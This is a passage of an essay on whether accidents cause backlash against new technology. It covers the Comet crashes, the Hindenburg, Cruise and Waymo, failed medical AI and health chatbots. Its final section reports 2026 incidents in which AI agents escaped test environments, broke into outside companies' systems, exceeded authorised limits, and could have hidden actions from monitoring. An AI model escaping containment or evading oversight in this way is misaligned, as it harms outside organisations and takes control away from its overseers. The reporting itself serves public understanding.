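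The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) blames no one for the decision to resume flights, since airlines did not normally ground a whole type of aircraft after one unexplained accident. That seems generous, because although De Havilland had designed the Comet carefully, putting passengers back on board before anyone knew the cause was a serious risk.

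The second grounding was certainly not an overreaction. BOAC's Comets had flown almost 25,000 hours. At about three hours a flight, the three losses amount to

25,000 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ≈ one break-up for every 2,800 flights.

### How the cabins burst

An airliner's cabin has to hold air at a much higher pressure than the thin air outside. In a Comet the difference was about 8¼ pounds per square inch, roughly 50% more than in other airliners, so the air pushed outwards on each square foot of wall with more than 1,000 pounds of force. The wall stretched slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent.

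Metal that survives one such stretch may break after thousands of them. Engineers call this metal fatigue, and it is why a paper clip snaps if you keep bending it back and forth. A tiny crack forms, often at a hole or a scratch, and grows a little with each stretch until the remaining metal suddenly tears. The greater the stress, meaning the force on each square inch, the fewer stretches the metal survives.

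Windows make this worse because the metal around each opening has to carry the load that the missing metal would have carried. This stress concentration is greatest at the corners, and a tight corner produces more of it than a gentle curve. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the corners of the Comet's windows, less than half of what would break the metal in a single pull. But this was an average over two or three inches, and investigators later estimated 43,000 at the very edge.

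Investigators found the problem by testing a whole aircraft. In April 1954 Sir Arnold Hall, who ran the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided to put a used Comet's cabin through thousands of simulated flights. His engineers built a tank around the cabin, filled both with water, and repeatedly pumped more into the cabin to raise its pressure. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* describes how they reproduced the strain of a three-hour flight in five minutes, with jacks bending the wings as rough air would. In late June the cabin split at the corner of an escape-hatch window.

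| Cabin | Pressurised flights, real or simulated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | About 18,000 | Cracked at a window corner |
| Comet in the Farnborough tank | 3,060 (1,230 real, 1,830 simulated) | Split at a hatch window |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 | Broke up |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 | Broke up |

De Havilland expected a Comet to last about 10,000 flights, and its own fatigue test seemed to confirm this by a wide margin. But the company ran the test on a section of cabin that it had already pressurized to twice the normal level to check its strength. According to the US aviation regulator's review, the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, that earlier check had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners and made it more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had been strengthened in this way. A stiff bulkhead that closed off the test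 section may also have changed the stresses around nearby windows.

Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the board that certified British aircraft, still had doubts, because if a typical cabin lasted 3,000 flights, it would be odd for two to burst after only about 1,000. The Farnborough engineers replied that the lifespans of supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ ninefold. In August, a fishing boat recovered the best evidence from the seabed, a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof with signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so fatigue is only the probable cause of that crash.

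The Elba fracture began at an opening in the roof for radio aerials, not at a passenger window, according to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The windows, which popular accounts describe as square and blame for the crashes, had rounded corners, though tighter ones than on later airliners. Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, estimated that the Elba crack grew from a flaw about a tenth of a millimetre across.

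The shape of the openings did matter. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reports on tests of another Comet cabin and focuses mainly on cracks at the window corners. The thin skin and the many bolt and rivet holes mattered too. *“Slight” Changes Needed*, a newspaper report from November 1954, says Hall told the inquiry that the design had no inherent defect and that the Comet needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening.

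### How long did passengers wait for jets?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1952 | Boeing's directors approve a prototype jet airliner |
| May 1952 | The Comet enters service |
| April 1954 | Comet flights end after the Naples crash |
| July 1954 | Boeing's prototype, the forerunner of the 707, makes its first flight |
| February 1955 | The British government publishes the inquiry's findings |
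| October 1955 | Pan American orders 20 Boeing 707s and 25 Douglas DC-8s |
| September 1956 | The Soviet Tupolev Tu-104 enters service |
| 4 October 1958 | A redesigned Comet, the Comet 4, begins the first transatlantic jet service |
| 26 October 1958 | The 707 begins flying the Atlantic |
| September 1959 | The DC-8 enters service |

For more than two years after the Naples crash, no airline carried passengers by jet, and Western airlines had no jets for four and a half years. But most of that gap was not a delay caused by the crashes, because the early Comets were few and small and could not cross the Atlantic without refuelling. There is little sign that the crashes slowed Boeing, which had committed to a jet before the Comet carried any paying passengers and flew its prototype three months after the Comet was grounded.

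The crashes did delay de Havilland's own plans. In 1952 Pan American had ordered three of a larger model of the Comet for delivery in 1956. If that aircraft had arrived on time, long-distance jet travel might have begun about two years earlier. In the meantime passengers flew in slower propeller aircraft, and most of them lost only some hours.

Even two years may be too high. The larger Comet would presumably have had the same weak cabin, so it could have arrived safely in 1956 only if somebody had discovered the weakness first. The Farnborough tank shows how little time this might have taken. Hall ordered the test on 18 April, and the cabin failed about ten weeks later. If Time's figure of five minutes a flight is right, the pumping itself took only

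1,830 × 5 minutes ≈ 153 hours,

or less than a week of continuous work. A similar test on an unused cabin in 1951 would have saved de Havilland a grounding of four and a half years, minus the time it needed to strengthen the aircraft. This is about the best example in aviation of caution costing less time than an accident. It is only clear in hindsight, however. Until the middle of 1952, engineers did not think that pressure cabins needed a separate fatigue test, and de Havilland's checks on the cabin's strength went well beyond what the rules required.

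The Comet had lost its lead by the time it returned. De Havilland built 114 Comets, including prototypes, and 77 of them were Comet 4s. Douglas built 556 DC-8s, and Boeing built about 1,000 aircraft of the 707 family.

The crashes do not explain all of this difference. The 707 could carry well over 100 passengers and the Comet 4 about 80, so the 707 was cheaper to run per passenger on busy routes. Without the crashes, de Havilland would have had several more years of sales and perhaps the money for a bigger successor, but Boeing might well have overtaken it anyway. De Havilland lost its independence around the end of the decade, when the British government was pressing aircraft companies to merge.

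### What Boeing and Douglas learned

The British hid very little about the cause of the crashes. The inquiry heard witnesses in public, and the minister announced its findings to Parliament on 16 February 1955 (Hansard, 1955). According to Aerossurance, de Havilland also described what it had learned in its magazine and discussed it with foreign companies.

It is harder to say how much the Americans relied on this. Boeing's prototype flew before the public hearings began, so the findings cannot have shaped its original design. But the 707 that airlines bought differed from the prototype in many respects, including a wider body, and Boeing had time to take account of the Comet. Douglas announced the DC-8 in June 1955, four months after the report.

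The 707 and the DC-8 had fail-safe structures. A fail-safe design assumes that something will eventually crack, so it includes other parts that can take over the load and barriers that stop a crack from spreading. De Havilland had instead tried to ensure that no important part of the Comet would crack during the aircraft's planned life. The FAA describes this difference but does not claim that Boeing got the idea from the Comet. Wanhill, Molent and Barter, in a reference article on aircraft failures, give the crashes more credit for making the industry aware of fatigue and of the value of fail-safe design.

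John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled American manufacturers privately admitting that they would have had the same accidents if the Comet had not had them first. He had an obvious reason to remember it that way, but the remark is plausible because nobody had much experience flying large pressurised cabins at such heights.

The clearest effect was on the rules. British regulators announced that makers of new pressurised airliners would have to provide at least two complete airframes for testing, one for strength and one for fatigue. From 1956 the rules also prohibited fatigue tests on a cabin that had already been through strength tests, which had been de Havilland's mistake. These changes made new aircraft more expensive to develop, but they plainly did not stop companies from developing them.

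### The Hindenburg

The Hindenburg, a German passenger airship filled with hydrogen, caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. The fire killed 36 people, about as many as died in the Comet crash near Elba, and commercial airship travel never recovered. Michael Wooldridge, who warns that AI could suffer the same fate, treats the fire as the cause of the airship's decline.

Aeroplanes were already overtaking airships, though. The Hindenburg took two or three days to cross the Atlantic. Pan American had started carrying passengers across the Pacific by flying boat seven months before the fire, and in 1939 it began flying them across the Atlantic in roughly a day. Airships also had a dreadful safety record. Britain had given up on them after the R101 crashed in 1930, and the loss of the American navy's Akron in 1933 killed 73 people, twice as many as the Hindenburg.

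Engineers knew that filling airships with helium would make them less likely to burn. But the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and would not sell it to Nazi Germany. The Germans finished a sister ship in 1938 but never used it for regular passenger service. The fire probably ended passenger airship travel a few years early, but travellers lost little because aeroplanes soon made the same journeys faster.

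AI as a whole has no competitor like this, but particular medical uses do, because drug companies can go back to older research methods. If AI had produced only slightly better results than those methods by the time of a serious accident, companies might abandon it permanently.

### Cruise and Waymo

A more recent case involves AI directly. In 2023 two companies were running driverless taxis in San Francisco: Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

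California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Officials said the company had not told them about the dragging when it first described the accident. Cruise's lawyers later reported that staff had tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned what it showed. In 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the accident was not the only reason.

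Waymo kept operating in the same city, and in March 2024, five months after the accident, California allowed it to expand its paid service to Los Angeles. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and investors valued it at $126 billion. But it recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses, and in January 2026 one hit a child near a school in California. Waymo continued its service while federal officials investigated.

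Surveys by the motoring organisation AAA found that 68% of American drivers were afraid of driverless cars early in 2023, and 66% still were a year later. Regulators nevertheless treated the accident and the poor disclosure as Cruise's failures, and they could see another company doing the same job with a better record. Similarly, Uber sold its self-driving division two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, while Waymo continued.

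### Who pays for a reckless company's accident

Rivals made the most difference in these cases. Passengers could turn from the Comet to the 707, from Cruise to Waymo, and from airships to aeroplanes. The technology survived when the rival used it too, as with jets and driverless cars. American nuclear power also had several reactor manufacturers, but that did not save the industry when utilities needed few new reactors.

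Finding the cause also helps, if people learn of it. Airlines could order jets in 1955 knowing why the Comets had failed and how to test for the same weakness. If the Elba wreckage had stayed on the seabed, they might have suspected that flying so high and fast was dangerous in itself. Whether the public blames the firm or the technology depends partly on whether people know the cause. Cruise failed to tell officials what had happened, which made it easy for them to blame the firm.

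A reckless AI developer might therefore destroy its own business without delaying cures by much. This weakens the argument that a backlash would hurt patients, but it gives a company hoping to profit from being first a selfish reason to be careful. De Havilland took the risk of going first, and the rest of the industry learned much about metal fatigue at de Havilland's expense, then sold the aircraft.

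The incentive is weaker if the public blames AI in general. The reckless company still loses its business, but its competitors lose theirs too, so it doesn't fall behind them. A company whose main fear is being overtaken may care less about that outcome, even though it is far worse for patients. Careful companies then have good reason to want an independent investigation that shows whose system failed and why.

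Such an investigation might not clear them. Boeing had no jet airliners in service in 1954, so it could correct any weakness before passengers were at risk. Leading AI companies already have millions of customers, and they train their models in similar ways. If investigators traced a disaster to a method all the companies used, publishing the cause would give governments a reason to restrict every one of them. Patients would also suffer if the one company blamed was the only one working on their disease.

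## Medical AI that failed to deliver what was promised

AI in hospitals has usually failed less visibly than the Comet did, by giving doctors poor advice or too many false alarms. Three products in particular disappointed their buyers: IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that warns of sepsis, and early software for reading mammograms. None provoked much backlash. If they delayed better tools, it was most likely because hospitals kept using them for too long.

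### Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM advertised its plans for health care the next day (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*). In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on a system to analyse patients' records, advise doctors on treatment and match patients with clinical trials.

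MD Anderson put its IBM Watson project on hold in late 2016. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* cites a university audit that put the cost at more than $62.1 million. Doctors never used the system, which did not work with the hospital's new patient records, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*. The audit also criticised how MD Anderson had handled the contracts, so the technology was not the only problem. The hospital remained interested in AI. Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports that the university was already inviting bids for similar work, and that IBM could apply.

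IBM also sold Watson for Oncology, a separate product that recommended treatments for individual patients. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) reports IBM's statement that it covered 13 cancers and was used by 230 hospitals. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* explains that specialists had to teach Watson how to treat each kind of patient. Buyers might have assumed instead that it worked out its advice from a mass of medical data.

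In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by the company's Watson system. In one test case, Watson suggested a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding, though the lung cancer patient was already bleeding severely. The documents attributed the errors to training Watson on a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*.

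Morris (2018) notes in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that Watson's bad advice harmed no patients. One reason may be that doctors did not trust it enough to follow it. The Daily Beast quotes a doctor at a Florida hospital who told IBM, "We bought it for marketing". In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm, after spending about $4 billion on acquisitions for it. IBM lost money and some of its reputation, but the affair did not lead to a new law.

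### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Patients do better if treatment starts early, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is in more than half of American hospitals, offered a model that calculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it adequately.

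*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

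The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. It was also often too late to be useful, because doctors had already begun treatment. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified had not received antibiotics in good time, which works out at

6,971 stays with an alert ÷ 183 ≈ 38

for each patient the model might have helped.

Epic's figures were better partly because it defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis to when a doctor intervened. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model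 of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 from independent tests.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022, about 17 months after the Michigan study. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It still produced many false alarms. When the team set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

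The public criticism probably helped bring about a better product, and a little more public anger might have helped patients. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the original. Several rival systems are reportedly more accurate than either. Hospitals may find it easier to use whatever comes with their record-keeping software, in which case a poor tool delays the adoption of a better one.

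### Computer-aided mammography

The same thing had happened earlier with mammograms, the X-rays that doctors use to look for breast cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots for a radiologist to look at again. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that the FDA first approved the software in 1998, Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and American radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008.

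In an early test, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists examined mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom later turned out to have cancer. With the detection software, the radiologists spotted the cancer in 42% of readings, compared with 32% without it. But they also wanted further tests for 24% of the healthy women, up from 17%. The software marked an average of 2.8 spots per woman. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,800 marks, while perhaps five of the women would have cancer.

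In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the best-known study of computer-aided detection software for mammograms in ordinary clinics. They examined records from 1998 to 2002 at 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% before adoption to 87.2% after. Biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear increase in the number of cancers found. A second study in 2011 also found more false alarms and no benefit.

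Clinics kept using computer-aided detection despite Fenton's study. A year after that study, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008) acknowledged the debate in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* but still expected the software to become more important. More than a decade later, Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019) described its use as widespread in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Medicare's payments presumably contributed to its continued use.

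Newer programs use deep learning, which learns what cancer looks like from many past images. The best test of one is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software assigned each mammogram to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

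| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers than the group screened without AI, with some 53,000 women in each, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of cancers, which is stronger evidence of a benefit, especially because the increase held for invasive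 cancers. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, but nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die.

Distrust left over from the older software can explain only part of the fourteen-year gap between Fenton's study and the start of the trial, because deep learning did not work well on images until about 2012. That distrust may even have been useful, if it persuaded researchers to run a large randomised trial before the new software spread. Adoption has continued since. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, concludes that AI has a role in the future of screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes its use in Germany.

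### Did doctors turn away from AI?

The overall figures show no sign of a collapse in medical AI. The FDA authorised six medical devices that use AI in 2015 and more than 200 in 2023, the year after IBM agreed to sell Watson Health. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who used AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. These figures do not rule out some delay, because adoption might have grown faster if the early products had worked.

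However, doctors have not mainly used AI for the purpose IBM advertised. In the 2024 survey, the most common uses included writing up notes and preparing discharge instructions, and only about one doctor in eight used AI to help with diagnosis. Just 35% of those surveyed said their enthusiasm for AI outweighed their concerns. Some of the early ambition seems to have shifted to paperwork, where mistakes are usually less dangerous and easier to correct.

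Newer systems can disappoint too. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, in which some clinicians had help from a large language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment, the figures slightly favoured the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance. The reviewers found no sign that the model caused harm.

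These tools all help diagnose or treat patients, but the largest hopes for AI are about discovering new cures. A drug company has little reason to abandon a useful research program because a hospital's sepsis alarm goes off too often.

### Health chatbots

A health chatbot advises patients directly, with no doctor to catch its mistakes. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York tested the health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients, varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

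The chatbot underestimated 52% of emergencies, a result that made headlines. This figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 33 of the answers, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. It did not underestimate the urgency in any of 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

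Its response to suicidal thoughts was arguably more worrying. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when a 27-year-old patient mentioned thinking about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal test results to the same description.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, question how well the 52% figure applies to chatbots in general. They gave basic versions of the same emergency cases to six other AI models, which underestimated 17% of them in the original multiple-choice format. When the models answered in their own words, they underestimated 50%, but every error was advice to see a doctor the same day. In an asthma case the researchers wrote themselves, one model chose the wrong letter in all 25 attempts, yet recommended emergency care all 25 times when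 it could answer freely. They did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that it is safe.

Other tests suggest that the problem is real but varies between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 of 50 high-risk breathing problems, and Grok 4.1 underestimated 11. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 psychiatric emergencies and expressed high confidence every time, so a user would get no warning that the advice was wrong.

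Medical chatbots also depend on patients describing their symptoms well. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios. Some had a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they liked, usually an internet search. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using them did so less than 35% of the time, a lower rate than in the group without chatbots. Many chatbot users left out important symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may ask better questions.

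### Disappointment and injury

Ramaswamy's team suggest that health chatbots may need safety checks before release, as medical devices do. But in January 2026, the month before the study appeared, the US FDA relaxed its guidance on low-risk wellness products and on some software that advises doctors.

Lawmakers have acted faster when there was an identifiable victim. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. That October California enacted a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Illinois had already banned the use of AI to provide therapy without a licensed professional. Both laws restrict particular uses and do not cover scan-reading software or drug research. This is some evidence that a backlash would not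 restrict all medical AI, although a disaster that killed thousands might lead to much broader rules.

The products that disappointed people may also have done considerable harm. Computer-aided mammography led to unnecessary biopsies, and some patients may have died because staff relied on a sepsis alarm that never sounded. But nobody could say which patients, because doctors also miss sepsis without software. Chatbots usually leave a transcript that a family can show to a court or a newspaper, so they are more likely than hospital software to provoke lawsuits and new laws, even if hospital software harms more people.

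## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the response to them

In 2026, AI systems from leading companies broke into other organisations' computers, which their developers had not intended. These incidents are the first direct test of the backlash argument on the most capable AI models. Politicians proposed many restrictions, but the first to take effect were those the companies imposed on themselves, and most of these lasted only days or weeks. Voters acted more decisively against data centres, which many of them already opposed for other reasons.

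### What happened

The incidents all involved AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's most powerful models escaped from their test through a previously unknown flaw. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the models roamed the internet for four days and also targeted a customer of another AI company.

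OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside companies since April. A contractor had given the models internet access that they should not have had, so they reached those systems without breaking out of a test environment.

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

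None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone. Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's September incident began with mistakes in how people had set up the systems, so more care would probably have prevented them. This somewhat supports the claim that haste causes accidents, though people also make such mistakes when they are not in a hurry.

### The companies' own pauses

Both companies paused some of their work. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August.

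| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of its models' hacking ability, and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
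| OpenAI, September | The October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |

According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool found in a lot of web software, so fixing it also helped other organisations.

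The repairs may not be complete. In October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reported that their review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked this.

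Only some of the 11 days were lost because of the accident, since OpenAI would also have needed time to find and fix the same flaws if it had looked for them in the spring. De Havilland lost far more time by not testing the Comet's cabin properly beforehand.

OpenAI's two training pauses total about 25 days. Clinical trials usually take years, so a delay of less than a month at one company would be hard to detect in when any cure arrives. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could cause a longer delay. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. But OpenAI had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, so its customers mainly lost the improvement between the two versions.

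### Bills, investigations and state laws

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), the bill would let federal officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models. A separate bill from Moran would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents.

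Like Kefauver's drug bill, some other proposals already existed when an accident drew attention to them. Senator Mark Warner had called for the National Security Agency to test the most powerful models before release, and in June President Trump had ordered federal agencies to work out how to review them. But Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that AI executives saw no chance of regulation passing at that point.

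Most of these bills would do little to slow medical research. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, bases its requirements on the developer's size, so a small company building its own drug-discovery program would probably avoid the heaviest ones. A kill switch could affect patients more, because shutting down a general-purpose model would also cut off any hospital or drug company that relied on it. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further by banning superintelligence and pausing AI development more broadly, which would directly delay the kind of AI that Amodei expects to produce cures.

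A resignation may have influenced the Senate more than the July attack on Hugging Face did. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, quit and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said that his resignation was the main reason senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* reports that the warning had 142 million views on X. Kasperson's team expected this kind of resignation to alarm people. However, the attack had already unsettled Washington, and Coxon might have attracted less attention without it.

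Officials were also investigating. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the July attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was looking into several AI companies, although Axios reported that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Investigations take up companies' time and money but do not stop them from training models.

California did pass laws. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither includes a kill switch. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the incidents may have helped them pass but did not inspire them.

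The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors that nobody can enforce in court. If the companies keep to it, it should cause little delay. It resembles the inspections that American utilities set up after Three Mile Island, although the utilities also had a strict regulator.

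### Public opinion before and after

Polls from September were mostly no worse for AI than those from before July, which suggests that the incidents did not turn many people against it. Quinnipiac University asked Americans twice in 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, found that 55% expected more harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, found that 53% did. The larger change came earlier, when the figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in the March release.

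Polls on the speed of AI development show the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a late September poll that put it at 64%. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so differences of a few points mean little, but there is no sign of a jump.

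Voters may have started to care more about AI without changing their views of its risks. In a survey taken just before the incidents, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In November, 56% of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. The two results are not directly comparable, because naming AI as one of two top issues is a much stricter test than calling it a major factor, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres.

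In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Respondents overwhelmingly supported independent safety standards, even if these slowed progress, but only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

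Americans also seem to judge medical AI separately from AI in daily life, which they view much less favourably. In March, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care and 43% expected the opposite. If Americans still made this distinction after a serious accident, politicians would have some reason to exempt medicine from new restrictions.

### Opposition to data centres

Americans disliked data centres well before the agents escaped, for reasons that better security at OpenAI would not have addressed. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building one in their community and 24% supported it. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, also cites companies' secretive deals with local officials, fear of job losses, and the failure of promised cures to appear so far.

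Data centres became a major issue in the November elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Voters around the country passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) describes how political groups that favoured faster AI development spent heavily but had little success.

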